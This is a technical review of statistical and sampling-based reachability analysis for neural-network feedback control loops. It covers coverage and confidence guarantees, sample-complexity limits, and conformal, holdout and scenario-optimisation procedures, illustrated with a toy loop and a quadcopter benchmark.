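# Statistical and data-driven reachability for neural control loops

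## Reachable sets, neural control loops and what sampling offers

Reachability analysis computes the states that a dynamical system can enter within a given time from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to check safety. If an aircraft cannot enter a collision state in the next five seconds, it will not collide in that time, provided that the model of the aircraft is right. The problem is well studied for conventional controllers, but it is much harder when a neural network computes the control inputs. Over the past few years, researchers have developed statistical methods alongside the provable ones. Statistical methods sample runs of the system, construct a set around them, and give a figure for how much probability the set may miss.

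### The loop and its reachable set

A neural control loop consists of a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, and a neural network that reads the plant's state and sets its inputs. Time advances in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the state, a list of n numbers such as positions, speeds and angles; π is the function that the network computes; u(k) is its output, the control input; w(k) is a disturbance, such as a gust; and f describes how the plant moves over one step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement a neural feedback system. Other names include neural feedback loop and neural-network controlled system. A run is one trajectory of the loop from a starting state over K steps, where K is the horizon.

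Let X(0) be the set of starting states and W the set of disturbances the analyst allows. The reachable set X(k+1) contains every state f(x, π(x), w) with x in X(k) and w in W. The sequence X(0), X(1), …, X(K) is called the flowpipe. Given a set A of unsafe states, the system is safe up to step K if none of these reachable sets contains a state in A. Akinwande and colleagues pair this "avoid" property with a "reach" property, which requires every run to arrive in a goal set at some step. Both properties cover only steps up to K, and in a purely discrete-time model they do not cover the times between steps.

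In general, X(k) cannot be computed exactly. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for nonlinear systems, it is undecidable whether a given state is reachable. Verification tools therefore compute a sound over-approximation, which is a set proven to contain every reachable state of the model. If that set does not overlap A, the loop is safe over the horizon. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. A tighter over-approximation makes an inconclusive result less likely.

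A loop small enough to solve by hand illustrates the difficulty. It has one state, the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k), and a tiny network that returns u = −x. Starting states lie between −1 and 1, and disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting the controller gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), so the reachable sets after one, two and three steps are [−0.6, 0.6], [−0.4, 0.4] and [−0.3, 0.3]. The flowpipe narrows because the controller pulls the state towards zero.

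### Pushing sets through the loop

Most sound methods work by set propagation, which Wang and colleagues describe as a cycle. In each control step, the tool computes a set containing every output the network can produce from the current state set, then pushes both sets together through the plant to get the state set for the next step. In the toy loop, x and u both lie in ±1. If the tool keeps only those two ranges, it has to allow for x = 1 and u = 1 together, a pair the controller never produces, and the bound after one step becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. After two steps it is 2.5 and after three 3.85, nearly thirteen times the true figure. More elaborate tools keep track of how the control depends on the state. POLAR-Express, for example, represents the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error (a Taylor model). The extra precision takes more time.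 On a plant with two states, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports an over-approximation error of 654,556 in 0.023 seconds for a method that treats network and plant separately, 207 in about 43 seconds for one that treats them jointly, and 12 in 670 seconds for the same joint method when it splits the starting set into pieces.

The excess grows with the horizon because the excess from each step is carried into the next. This can happen even when the plant is known exactly. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool encloses each rotated square in an upright box. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is sixteen times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect. Larger networks add to the excess. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative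 ones into zero. Wherever an input could have either sign, the tool must split the calculation into two cases or accept a looser bound, and a large network has many such neurons. Cutting the starting set into small pieces helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Dividing each of six coordinates into ten intervals gives a million boxes. Akinwande and colleagues describe a trade-off in the field between precision and scalability, in which the highly precise methods scale poorly.

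### Sampling runs instead

The sampling approach to the toy loop has three stages. First, the analyst simulates runs, which requires a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances. Suppose both are uniform over their intervals (the next section discusses what this choice commits the analyst to). Second, the analyst draws a set around the simulated runs, perhaps ±0.59 at step one, ±0.38 at step two and ±0.27 at step three. Third, the analyst assesses how much this set may miss by simulating fresh runs and counting how many leave the set at any step. Suppose 459 fresh runs all stay inside. If the set missed more than 1% of runs, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99 to the power 459, which is just under 1%.

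Two probabilities have entered, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart. Coverage, written 1−ε, is the probability that a new run from the stated distribution stays inside the set. Confidence, written 1−β, is the probability, over the random choice of the sampled runs, that the coverage statement is true. In the toy loop both ε and β are 0.01. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write the combined guarantee as

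P^N( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β,

where R̂ is the computed set, V(R̂) is the probability that a new sample falls outside it, and P^N is the probability over the N sampled runs. The β is there because a sample can be unlucky: now and then 459 runs will all happen to miss a large hole in the set. Some conformal results fold both layers into one number by averaging over the calibration sample, and the vocabulary in the literature is unsteady. Several of the papers below use "confidence" for what is here called coverage.

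This procedure scales because it needs only a simulator, not the equations of the plant or the weights of the network. The number of runs, 459, does not depend on the number of states in the loop, the size of the network or the length of the horizon, though increasing any of these makes each simulation take longer. Passing the check does not show that the set is tight, because a uselessly wide set would pass just as well. Dietrich and colleagues warn that the methods which exploit the system's structure to get closer bounds need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of states.

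The toy loop also shows what gets lost. If the state starts at 1 and the disturbance is 0.1 at every step, the state goes to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, all of which lie outside the sampled set. If the unsafe region begins at 0.28, the set after three steps is clear of it and the coverage statement is true, but the loop can still enter the region. In this example, integrating the distribution shows that at most about one run in a thousand leaves the set, so the coverage statement was even cautious. A sound method either proves that no such run can occur or is inconclusive. A coverage claim bounds how often such runs occur, and only under the distribution the analyst sampled from.

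A coverage claim asserts more than an ordinary test campaign can, although it does not assert that no run will fail. Akinwande and colleagues class sampling with falsification, the search for runs that violate a requirement, and say that industry uses it widely because it scales but that it cannot provide formal guarantees. Wang and colleagues make the same point about simulation, saying that sampled starting states cannot establish that *no* run hits an obstacle. Both are right about this limit. Test engineers usually pick cases by judgement, looking for trouble, which helps them find faults but is a poor way to estimate a probability. If 459 hand-picked cases produce no failure, we can infer nothing about ε, because the cases are not draws from any stated distribution. The coverage claim depends on independent draws, and on a set that the analyst fixed before looking at the checking runs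 (or adjusted afterwards only by a rule whose effect the theory accounts for). If an analyst sees one run escape, widens the set to include it and then reports zero escapes, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A quadcopter as running example

Much of the literature can be compared on a single benchmark, a quadcopter that hovers around a set height under a neural controller. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) takes the equations and the controller from the benchmarks of POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) reuses the same loop.

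The state has twelve coordinates: three each for position, velocity, angle (roll, pitch and yaw) and rotation rate. The position and velocity coordinates each start between −0.2 and 0.2, and the angles and rotation rates start at zero, so the starting set is a six-dimensional box in a twelve-dimensional space. The simulator draws starting states uniformly from this box. Gaussian noise enters all twelve equations, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for position and velocity and 0.01 for the others. The 2023 experiments ran for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds and the 2024 experiments for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, so both cover five seconds of flight. Excluding the starting state, a run is a list of 600 numbers in the 2023 experiments and 1,200 in the 2024 ones, and the flowpipe has to contain all of them at once.

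Because the noise is Gaussian, it can take any value, so after a single step every state is reachable in the strict sense and no bounded set contains them all. The loop as simulated therefore has no useful sound flowpipe. A sound tool has to drop or cap the noise, and then it analyses a slightly different system. The benchmark is hard even without the noise. When Wang and colleagues ran a quadrotor task from the same POLAR collection in 2023, their own tool computed sets for it, but all six rival tools failed, one of them after a single control step.

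### From statistical model checking to conformal prediction

Verification by sampling is older than neural controllers. In statistical model checking, which took shape in the early 2000s, users simulate a stochastic model many times and apply a statistical test to decide whether a property, such as "no collision within ten minutes", holds with at least a required probability. The result applies only to that property, and the method does not produce a set that an engineer could later compare with another unsafe region.

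Scenario optimisation, which dates from operations research around 1991, produces sets. To find a solution that satisfies a constraint with high probability, the analyst imposes the constraint on N sampled scenarios and solves the resulting ordinary optimisation problem. A theorem then bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint in a new scenario, in terms of N and the number of variables being optimised. Alex Devonport and Murat Arcak applied this to reachability in 2020 by fitting a small set, such as an ellipsoid, around sampled end states. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) lists several other data-driven methods from the same period: a 2017 tool that learned how sensitive runs are to their starting state, a 2020 classifier that separated reachable from unreachable states, and a 2021 method that fitted a polynomial (a Christoffel function) to the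 samples.

Conformal prediction came from statistics and machine learning, and Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published the standard book on it in 2005. It takes any predictor, scores its errors on fresh data, and sets a threshold at one of the ranked scores so that the next error falls below it with a chosen probability. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, so it suits systems whose equations are unknown. In 2023 Hashemi and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the loop, ran an existing sound reachability tool on that network, and widened the resulting flowpipe by conformal bounds on the network's errors. They bounded each coordinate at each step separately and added up the failure probabilities. For the quadcopter at 99.99% coverage over 100 steps, this method would have required at least 24 million calibration runs. Their 2024 version gave each run a single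 score and used 20,000 runs. It also allowed for a difference between the simulator and the real system. In 2025 they used smaller networks, each predicting one segment of the horizon, and tighter error boxes to handle a car powertrain with 27 states over 4,000 time steps at 95% coverage.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) puts conformal intervals around unknown dynamics at each step and trains the controller so that the guarantee extends further into the future. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) states coverage and confidence as two separate levels, where the 2023 result gave only one. Dietrich and colleagues show that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with discarded samples produce the same reachable set when their parameters are suitably matched. These two lines of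 work began in different fields, but they are more closely related than their separate literatures suggest.

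## Stating the claim: worst case over a set or probability over a distribution

A safety requirement for a control loop is usually about sets. For instance, from any hover within a stated distance of the target height, and in any wind up to a stated speed, the aircraft must stay below the ceiling. The wind here is a set-valued uncertainty, meaning we know only that it lies in a certain set. A stochastic uncertainty also has a probability distribution. Sampling requires a distribution, so an analyst who wants to sample from a set has to supply one that the requirement did not contain. Dietrich and colleagues define the reachable set over a set of starting states and a set of disturbance signals, then explicitly put a distribution on each before drawing any runs. Every coverage figure is relative to that choice, so changing the distribution can make a true claim false even if the plant, the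 network and the requirement stay the same.

### What uniform sampling assumes

In many dimensions, the uniform distribution gives very little probability to the corners of a set, although analysts often choose it because it seems to favour no part of the set. In one corner of the quadcopter's starting box, all six position and velocity coordinates lie between 0.16 and their limit of 0.2, a region one tenth as long as the box on each side. Starts there are probably among the hardest, because the vehicle is far from its set point and moving further away. Under uniform sampling this corner has probability 0.1^6 = 10^-6, so 20,000 runs have only a 2% chance of including a start from it. The box has 64 such corners with a total probability of 0.000064, so a claim of 99.99% coverage could be true even if every run from every corner left the computed set. The corresponding corner of a twelve-dimensional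 box has probability 10^-12.

These figures assume that the coordinates are independent as well as uniform. If the six coordinates always rose and fell together, each could still be uniform over its own range, but the corner would have probability 0.1. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) interprets the result of uniform sampling more modestly, as a proportion of the set's volume. This interpretation needs no assumption about how often each state occurs, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

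Disturbances raise the same problem over time. Suppose a disturbance between −1 and 1 acts at each of 100 steps and the effects add up. If the values are independent and uniform, each has variance 1/3, so the sum has variance 100/3 and standard deviation 5.8. About 999 sums in 1,000 lie within ±19. An adversary, meaning an imagined opponent who always picks the worst allowed value, can reach 100. But real gusts last longer than one step. If the disturbance keeps each value for ten steps, the standard deviation rises to 18, and if it keeps one value throughout, to 58. Feedback reduces the gap between the worst case and the probabilistic range. In the toy loop of the previous section, which halves the state at each step, the disturbances can never add more than 0.2 to the state, which is about three standard deviations.

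In *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) object to treating random noise as an adversary, because the worst sequence almost never occurs. They also object to a common compromise, which is to find a bound that the noise stays within with high probability and then assume the worst case within it. This is valid, but it can leave the result almost as loose as before. If the total risk in the 100-step sum is to be 0.1%, dividing it equally allows 0.001% for each step. The bound on each disturbance then shrinks only from 1 to 0.99999, and the bound on the sum from 100 to 99.999, although ±19 would have been enough.

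When the requirement is to reach a goal, worst-case and probabilistic analyses can give opposite answers. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) gives a small example in which the disturbance determines whether the state stays in a waiting region or moves on to the goal. An adversary choosing the disturbance can keep the state waiting forever, but under random noise the state eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

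### Choosing the distribution from operating data

The best defence of a probabilistic claim is that the distribution describes how people actually use the system. An operator with logs of 10,000 flights can draw starting states from them, and coverage then means the share of such flights that stay inside the set. A worst-case set has no such link to experience, and somebody has to choose it too. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) illustrates this second point with a plant that has two uncertain coefficients, both Gaussian. A worst-case design gives a controller that is stable for every pair of values in a box holding 91% of the probability. Another controller is unstable on 0.02% of the box by volume. Over the whole Gaussian distribution, however, the worst-case controller is unstable with probability 2.3%, 112 times the figure for the other controller, because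 it fails as soon as one coefficient exceeds 10 and the box ends at 7. In another case, the box holds 99% of the probability and the ratio is about 22,000.

Chen and colleagues picked the constants, so these cases show that such a reversal can happen but not how often it does. The results also depend on the Gaussian distribution being right. The narrower point still seems to me hard to dispute, which is that a proof over a set covers nothing outside it, and the choice of set is a modelling decision with its own risk.

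Operating data also have limits. If none of the 10,000 logged flights started in the quadcopter's corner, and the flights are independent draws, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of starting there is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound is 300 times the probability under uniform sampling. Logs also depend on the controller in use, and a new network may steer the vehicle into states that the old one avoided. Logs cannot give a distribution for something an attacker can choose, such as a false sensor signal, so it is better to leave such an unknown set-valued.

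### Worst case over some inputs, probability over the rest

A claim can treat some unknowns each way. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen define a probabilistic reachable set by a condition of this form, in the notation of the previous section:

for every x(0) in X(0) and every input sequence d in D, P( x(k) ∈ R̂(k) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The starting state and the input d range over sets, and only the noise w is random. Whether "for every start" comes before or after the probability changes the claim. "For every start, the probability of staying inside is at least 99%" is different from "the probability is at least 99% that runs from every start would stay inside", and both differ from a claim that averages over starts.

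The toy loop, with its uniform disturbances and a sampled set of ±0.59 at step one, separates all three.

| Claim about the toy loop's sampled set | Probability of leaving the set |
|---|---|
| Average over starts and disturbances | at most about 0.1% |
| Worst single start, then probability over disturbances | at least 5% |
| Probability that some start would leave, given one shared disturbance sequence | at least 10% |

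The 5% comes from the start x = 1. The state after one step is 0.5 + w, which exceeds 0.59 whenever w exceeds 0.09, or in one draw out of twenty. If we may pick the start after seeing the disturbance, x = −1 also fails whenever w is below −0.09, and the figure doubles to 10%. The same set is therefore a factor of ten below a 1% limit on average, but exceeds it by a factor of at least five when the start can be anywhere in a set. The last row applies to a fleet of vehicles that meet the same gust from different starting states.

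Sampling alone can support the middle row only for a finite list of starts. To check 100 starts at 99% coverage with joint confidence 99%, the analyst can allow each start a confidence failure of 0.0001, which takes 917 runs without an escape per start, or 91,700 in all. The starts in between remain unchecked. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen cover them by pairing each noisy run with a noise-free run that has the same start and inputs. They find a radius r such that, for any start and inputs, the two runs are at most r apart at step k with probability at least 1 − ε. A sound tool computes a set that contains every noise-free run. Widening that set by r in every direction gives a set that satisfies the mixed claim, because the noisy run is within r of a state in the original set with at least that probability.

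In the toy loop, the noise-free set after three steps is ±0.125. The noise adds 0.25w(0) + 0.5w(1) + w(2), which is within ±0.144 in 99% of draws, so ±0.269 contains the state at step three with at least 99% probability. The sound worst-case set is ±0.3. In a nonlinear loop, it is harder to find r, the distance that the noisy and noise-free runs stay within with 99% probability. A standard method is to bound the average squared distance between the two runs and apply Markov's inequality, but in the toy loop this gives r = 0.66, nearly four times the largest deviation that can occur. A sharper bound has been derived and is reported to be exact for linear systems. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) derives such a bound in continuous time.

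### Probability missed and distance missed

All of these claims measure the probability of the states a set misses, but they don't limit how far outside the set those states can be. For example, the true reachable set could have a thin arm, extending into the path of another aircraft, that only one run in 100,000 enters. An estimate that omits the arm misses a probability of 0.00001 but may be wrong by a hundred metres.

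The Hausdorff distance measures error in the second sense. It is the greatest distance from any point in either of two sets to the other set. If it is at most r, the computed set widened by r contains every reachable state. A bound on this distance would therefore give the same guarantee as a sound method, except that it would hold only at some confidence level.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many runs such a guarantee takes. They consider a closed loop in continuous time, dx/dt = F(x), with n state variables and no noise. Only the starting state is random, and the estimator sees only where each run is at time T. They make three assumptions:

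- The starting set has the volume of a ball of radius R, and is thick enough that every point in it lies in some ball of radius r₀ inside the set. This excludes outward corners and spikes.
- F is L-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Two runs can then move apart by a factor of at most e^{LT}.
- The sampling density is nowhere in the starting set less than ρ times the uniform density, with ρ between 0 and 1.

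Together these give a lower bound on the probability of landing near any reachable state. Take a ball of radius r around the state. Every start within e^{-LT}r of the state's own starting point ends up in the ball. For r up to e^{LT}r₀, the thickness condition guarantees that these starts fill at least a ball of half that radius. Dividing by the volume of the starting set and allowing for ρ, the probability of landing in the ball is at least

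ρ · 2^{-n} · e^{-nLT} · (r/R)^n.

If the computed set misses less probability than this, every reachable state is within r of it, because otherwise the set would miss the whole ball. But the required coverage is extreme. With n = 12, LT = 1, R/r = 10 and uniform sampling, the missed probability would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-21.

The number of runs follows from a covering argument. Cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2. Once every ball contains a sampled endpoint, every reachable state is within r of a sample. The chance that a given ball stays empty falls exponentially with N, and adding these chances over all the balls shows that

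N ≥ (4^n e^{nLT} R^n / (ρ r^n)) · [ log(8^n e^{nLT} R^n / r^n) + log(1/δ) ]

runs are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ (their δ is the β of the previous section). This holds for any estimate that contains all the sampled endpoints. It limits only what the estimate leaves out; how far the estimate extends beyond the reachable set depends on its shape.

Liu and colleagues then prove that no estimator can escape this kind of growth. If

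N < (e^{nLT} R^n / (2^{n+1} r^n)) · log(1/(2δ)),

then for every estimator there is a system satisfying the assumptions on which its Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. The proof uses two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole in it, that differ only in where the hole is. The flow expands the hole until its radius is just over 2r, so an estimate accurate to r would reveal which of the two systems produced the data. But the data look the same unless some run ends where the other system has its hole. In the worked case, one run does so with probability about 2.5 × 10^-14.

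For n = 12, LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.01, e^{12} is about 163,000, R^n/r^n is 10^12, 2^{13} is 8,192 and log 50 is about 3.9, which gives about 8 × 10^13 runs. At a million simulated runs per second, this would take two and a half years. The theorem requires r₀ to be at most R/4, and at this accuracy r₀ must also be at least about 0.08R. The number of runs is very different in lower dimensions.

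| State variables n | Runs below which every estimator fails on some system | Runs that always suffice (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 | 180,000 |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^13 |
| 12 | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^26 |

The 459 runs in the previous section supported only a claim about probability. A claim about distance needs a number of runs that depends on the dimension n. Liu and colleagues describe their two bounds on this number as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is fair when n is fixed and r shrinks. At n = 12, however, the bounds differ by a factor of two trillion, so the order (e^{LT}R/r)^n describes how the number of runs grows but is little help in deciding how many to plan for.

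### How far the lower bound reaches

The bound is a worst case over systems, so a particular loop may need far fewer runs. Controllers usually make runs converge, but the bound doesn't account for this because its constant L is never negative. An extension of the work, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), replaces L with a constant μ that is negative when runs converge. In a planar test system with μ = −1 and L = 4.1, the measured error after two time units fell to 13% of its initial value, whereas a bound based on L would allow it to grow about 3,800-fold. The extension also allows starting sets with corners, which require more runs. For a family of systems broad enough to include boxes, the lower bound in the worked case rises to about 3 × 10^17 runs.

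A more basic limit is that the estimator in the original proof is given neither the dynamics nor the starting set. The proof uses two systems with the same dynamics that differ only in the starting set, but an engineer verifying a control loop normally knows the starting set, having written it into the requirement. The extension states that the theorem does not cover algorithms given both the starting set and the dynamics. It leaves open how many runs an analyst who knows only the starting set would need.

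The density assumption also matters when sampling from operating data. Real starting states are usually sparse near the edge of their range, so a distribution fitted to them may have almost no density there. Liu and colleagues tested three sampling densities on the same disc of starting states, with the same dynamics. One was uniform, and the other two fell to zero at the edge as the second and fourth power of the distance from it. After a million runs, the mean Hausdorff error of a polynomial-based estimate was 0.007 for the uniform density, 0.06 for the second power and 0.18 for the fourth. Sampling from operating data can therefore give a more meaningful failure rate but a less accurate estimate of the set's boundary.

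They also tested the effect of dimension on a less artificial system by simulating robot arms with two, three and four links under a conventional tracking controller, which gives four, six and eight state variables. They estimated the reachable set after one second as the convex hull of the endpoints, the smallest convex set containing them, and fitted the error as a power of N. With uniform sampling, the exponents were −0.28, −0.21 and −0.17, so halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. These rates are better than the worst-case exponent of −1/n, which is −0.125 for eight variables. The extension repeated the experiment with a modified set-up. The exponents were somewhat larger in magnitude, from −0.33 to −0.22, and again shrank as the dimension grew.

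The lower bound applies to independent samples, not to adaptive sampling, in which earlier endpoints determine where the next runs start. Liu and colleagues tried one adaptive scheme, which moves the starts to push endpoints outwards. With 3,000 runs it reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% on the three arms, but its exponents also flattened, from −0.35 to −0.22. They head this experiment with the claim that the curse of dimensionality "cannot be circumvented", but their evidence shows only that this scheme did not circumvent it on three arms. Whether a better scheme could remains open.

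## Turning sampled runs into a coverage guarantee

The toy loop's check of 459 runs would work in any dimension, because the analyst reduces each run to a single score that measures how large the set would have to be to contain the run. In the toy loop, where the sampled set is ±0.59, ±0.38 and ±0.27, the score can be the largest of |x(1)|/0.59, |x(2)|/0.38 and |x(3)|/0.27. A run stays inside exactly when its score is at most 1, and any other threshold q gives the same set scaled by q.

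Analysts use three main procedures to turn N scores into a guarantee: the holdout test, split conformal prediction, and scenario optimisation with discarded samples. All three rest on one sum,

B(m, N, ε) = Σ_{j=0}^{m} C(N, j) ε^j (1−ε)^{N−j},

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from N. This is the probability that at most m of N independent runs leave a set that misses exactly ε.

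### Testing a finished set on fresh runs

The holdout test leaves the set as it is and measures how much it misses.

1. Finish the set, then fix N and β.
2. Simulate N fresh runs and count the number m that leave the set.
3. Report the largest ε for which B(m, N, ε) is at least β.

The third step is called binomial tail inversion. B falls steadily as ε rises, so bisection finds the answer. The reported ε is too small only when the count is so low that a count that low or lower had probability below β, which happens with probability at most β. If 3 of the toy loop's 459 checking runs had left the set, ε at 99% confidence would have been about 2.2% instead of 1%.

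When no run leaves, the sum has a single term, (1−ε)^N, and the calculation behind the toy loop's 459 runs becomes a general rule. The analyst can claim ε with confidence 1−β if

(1−ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε),

which for small ε is close to ln(1/β)/ε. At ε = 10^-4 and β = 0.05 the rule requires 29,956 runs. Extra confidence is cheap: β = 10^-9 takes about 207,000 runs, seven times as many. Extra coverage is expensive, since dividing ε by ten multiplies N by ten. Escapes also cost runs. To support the same claim at β = 0.05 with one escape, the analyst needs about 47,400 runs, and with ten escapes about 170,000.

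### Moving the set to a ranked score

Split conformal prediction fixes the coverage and resizes the set to match.

1. Fix the score, N and ε.
2. Simulate N calibration runs and sort their scores.
3. Set q to the r-th smallest score, where r = (N+1)(1−ε), rounded up.
4. Use the set of all runs with score at most q.

The proof uses symmetry. The new score and the N calibration scores come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the N+1 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds q only if it lands in one of the top N+1−r places. The probability of this is (N+1−r)/(N+1), which is at most ε. For 99.99% coverage, the rule needs at least 9,999 runs, a third of what the zero-violation rule requires.

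This guarantee needs fewer runs because it is weaker. The symmetry argument averages over the calibration runs as well as the new run, which gives what statisticians call marginal coverage. An engineer calibrates once and then uses the resulting set, so the coverage of that particular set matters. It equals the share of the score distribution that lies below q. If the scores are continuous, the share below each calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage is then distributed like the r-th smallest of N uniform random numbers, which is Beta(r, N+1−r) for any plant or network.

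With N = 20,000, the number of runs in the 2024 quadcopter experiments, and a nominal coverage of 99.99%, r = 19,999, so q is the second-largest score and coverage follows Beta(19999, 2). Mean coverage is just over 99.99%, but the probability that coverage falls below 99.99% is B(1, 20000, 10^-4), or about 41%. An unqualified certificate of 99.99% coverage would be false that often. The shortfall is usually modest, as only one calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 2.4 runs in 10,000.

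To add a confidence level, the analyst finds the largest m for which B(m, N, ε) ≤ β and sets q to the (m+1)-th largest score. With 20,000 runs, 99.99% coverage and β = 0.05, no such m exists, because there is a 13.5% chance that even the largest score covers less than 99.99%. At 95% confidence, the largest score guarantees 99.985% coverage.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* tests both rank rules on a linear system with five states. It repeats the calibration 1,000 times, using 100 runs each time and a coverage target of 95%. The ordinary rule picks the fifth-largest score and missed the target in 44.2% of the repetitions. The stricter rule, with β = 0.05, picks the second-largest and missed it in 3.7%. The stricter rule gives larger sets, but the difference shrinks with more data. Its final set was 39% larger in volume with 59 calibration runs, the fewest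 it can use at these levels, and 3% larger with 5,000.

### Building the set and discarding samples

Scenario optimisation builds the set and certifies it with the same runs.

1. Choose a family of sets described by d adjustable numbers, with constraints that are convex in those numbers, and fix N, ε and β.
2. Find the largest m for which C(m+d−1, m) · B(m+d−1, N, ε) ≤ β.
3. Simulate N runs, discard m whose removal shrinks the set, and compute the smallest set in the family that contains the rest.

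Building and certifying a set from the same sample takes more runs as d grows, because a flexible set can be fitted closely to that sample. An ellipsoid around the end states of a loop with twelve state variables has d = 90. With no runs discarded, ε = 10^-4 and β = 0.05, it needs about 1.06 million runs, while a holdout test of a finished ellipsoid needs 29,956.

Discarding runs introduces the factor C(m+d−1, m), which grows quickly. Discarding 90 runs from this ellipsoid raises the requirement to about 4.75 million. According to *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025), the factor disappears if the analyst discards runs in batches of d, each time removing those that determine the current set. This lowers the requirement to about 2 million. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) proves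 that the bound for such a scheme is exact for some convex programs, so no tighter bound for this scheme can hold for all convex programs.

Many useful families of sets are not convex in this sense. A variant called wait-and-judge handles them by building the set first, then counting the runs whose removal would change it. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, compared this variant with the holdout test at β = 10^-9, giving each method 3,000 simulated end states. Wait-and-judge used all of them to build the set, while the holdout test split them between building and testing.

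| System | Best holdout split (building/testing) | Holdout ε and time | Wait-and-judge ε and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, 2 states | 1,500/1,500 | 1.8%, 10–15 seconds | 3.5%, 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor model, 6 states | 1,000/2,000 | 1.9%, 35–50 seconds | 5.1%, 5.5 hours |

The sets were almost the same size by the measure used. Wait-and-judge is slow because it solves the optimisation again with each run left out. Very uneven splits did badly. For example, a set built from 2,990 runs and tested on 10 had ε = 87.4%, the value the zero-violation rule gives for ten runs. Dietrich and colleagues picked the best of nine splits after seeing the results, which strictly multiplies β by nine, but this makes no practical difference when β is 10^-9.

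### One sum behind three procedures

With one score per run, the threshold is the only adjustable number, so d = 1. The scenario condition then reduces to B(m, N, ε) ≤ β, and the smallest set that contains all but the m highest-scoring runs has its threshold at the (m+1)-th largest score. The stricter conformal rule gives the same threshold. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove the correspondence in both directions and derive the Beta law from scenario theory. The procedures still differ in the order in which the analyst commits to each choice.

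| Procedure | Fixed beforehand | Read off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout test | the set, N, β | ε |
| Conformal, average coverage | the score, N, ε | the threshold q |
| Conformal, stated confidence | the score, N, ε, β | the threshold q |
| Scenario with discarding | the family of sets, N, ε, β (and so m) | the set |

Robust conformal prediction, which a later section covers, relaxes the shared requirement that new runs follow the sampled distribution.

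In a 2026 case study, Dietrich and colleagues fitted an ellipse with a volume of about 19.5 to 1,500 end states of the Duffing oscillator. They then resized it once with conformal prediction and once with the one-dimensional scenario program, using ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-9. With 72,347 runs, the two resulting ellipses were almost the same. With 1,047 runs, the scenario program discarded 6 runs and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. They conclude that conformal prediction needs more data to give a guarantee with a stated confidence.

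That conclusion depends on the rank rule. Their conformal threshold came from the rule for average coverage, which leaves 51 of the 1,047 runs outside. A set chosen in this way covers less than 95% in nearly half of all draws, so the two ellipses in the comparison carry different promises. The stricter conformal rule at the same ε and β would have given the same ellipse as the scenario program, and it works from 405 runs upwards. (The 6 discards come from an explicit formula that errs on the safe side. The exact sum allows 15.)

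Most of their practical advice still holds after this correction. They recommend the holdout test for tight bounds with few assumptions, scenario optimisation for building and certifying a set in one step, and conformal prediction for improving a poor initial set. They also recommend the one-dimensional scenario program over conformal prediction when the analyst wants a stated confidence, but under the stricter rank rule the two are the same calculation, so choosing between them makes no difference.

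### Pick-to-Learn

Holding back runs for testing is a minor loss in simulation but a serious one when each run is a test flight. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses all the runs to certify a set, which the analyst can build with any algorithm. The method begins with an initial set and an empty list. In each round, it finds the run furthest outside the current set, adds that run to the list, and rebuilds the set from the list alone. It stops when every run not on the list lies inside the set.

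If the list ends with t of the N runs, the guarantee holds with confidence 1−β for the ε that solves

(β/N) Σ_{i=t}^{N−1} [C(i, t)/C(N, t)] (1−ε)^{−(N−i)} = 1.

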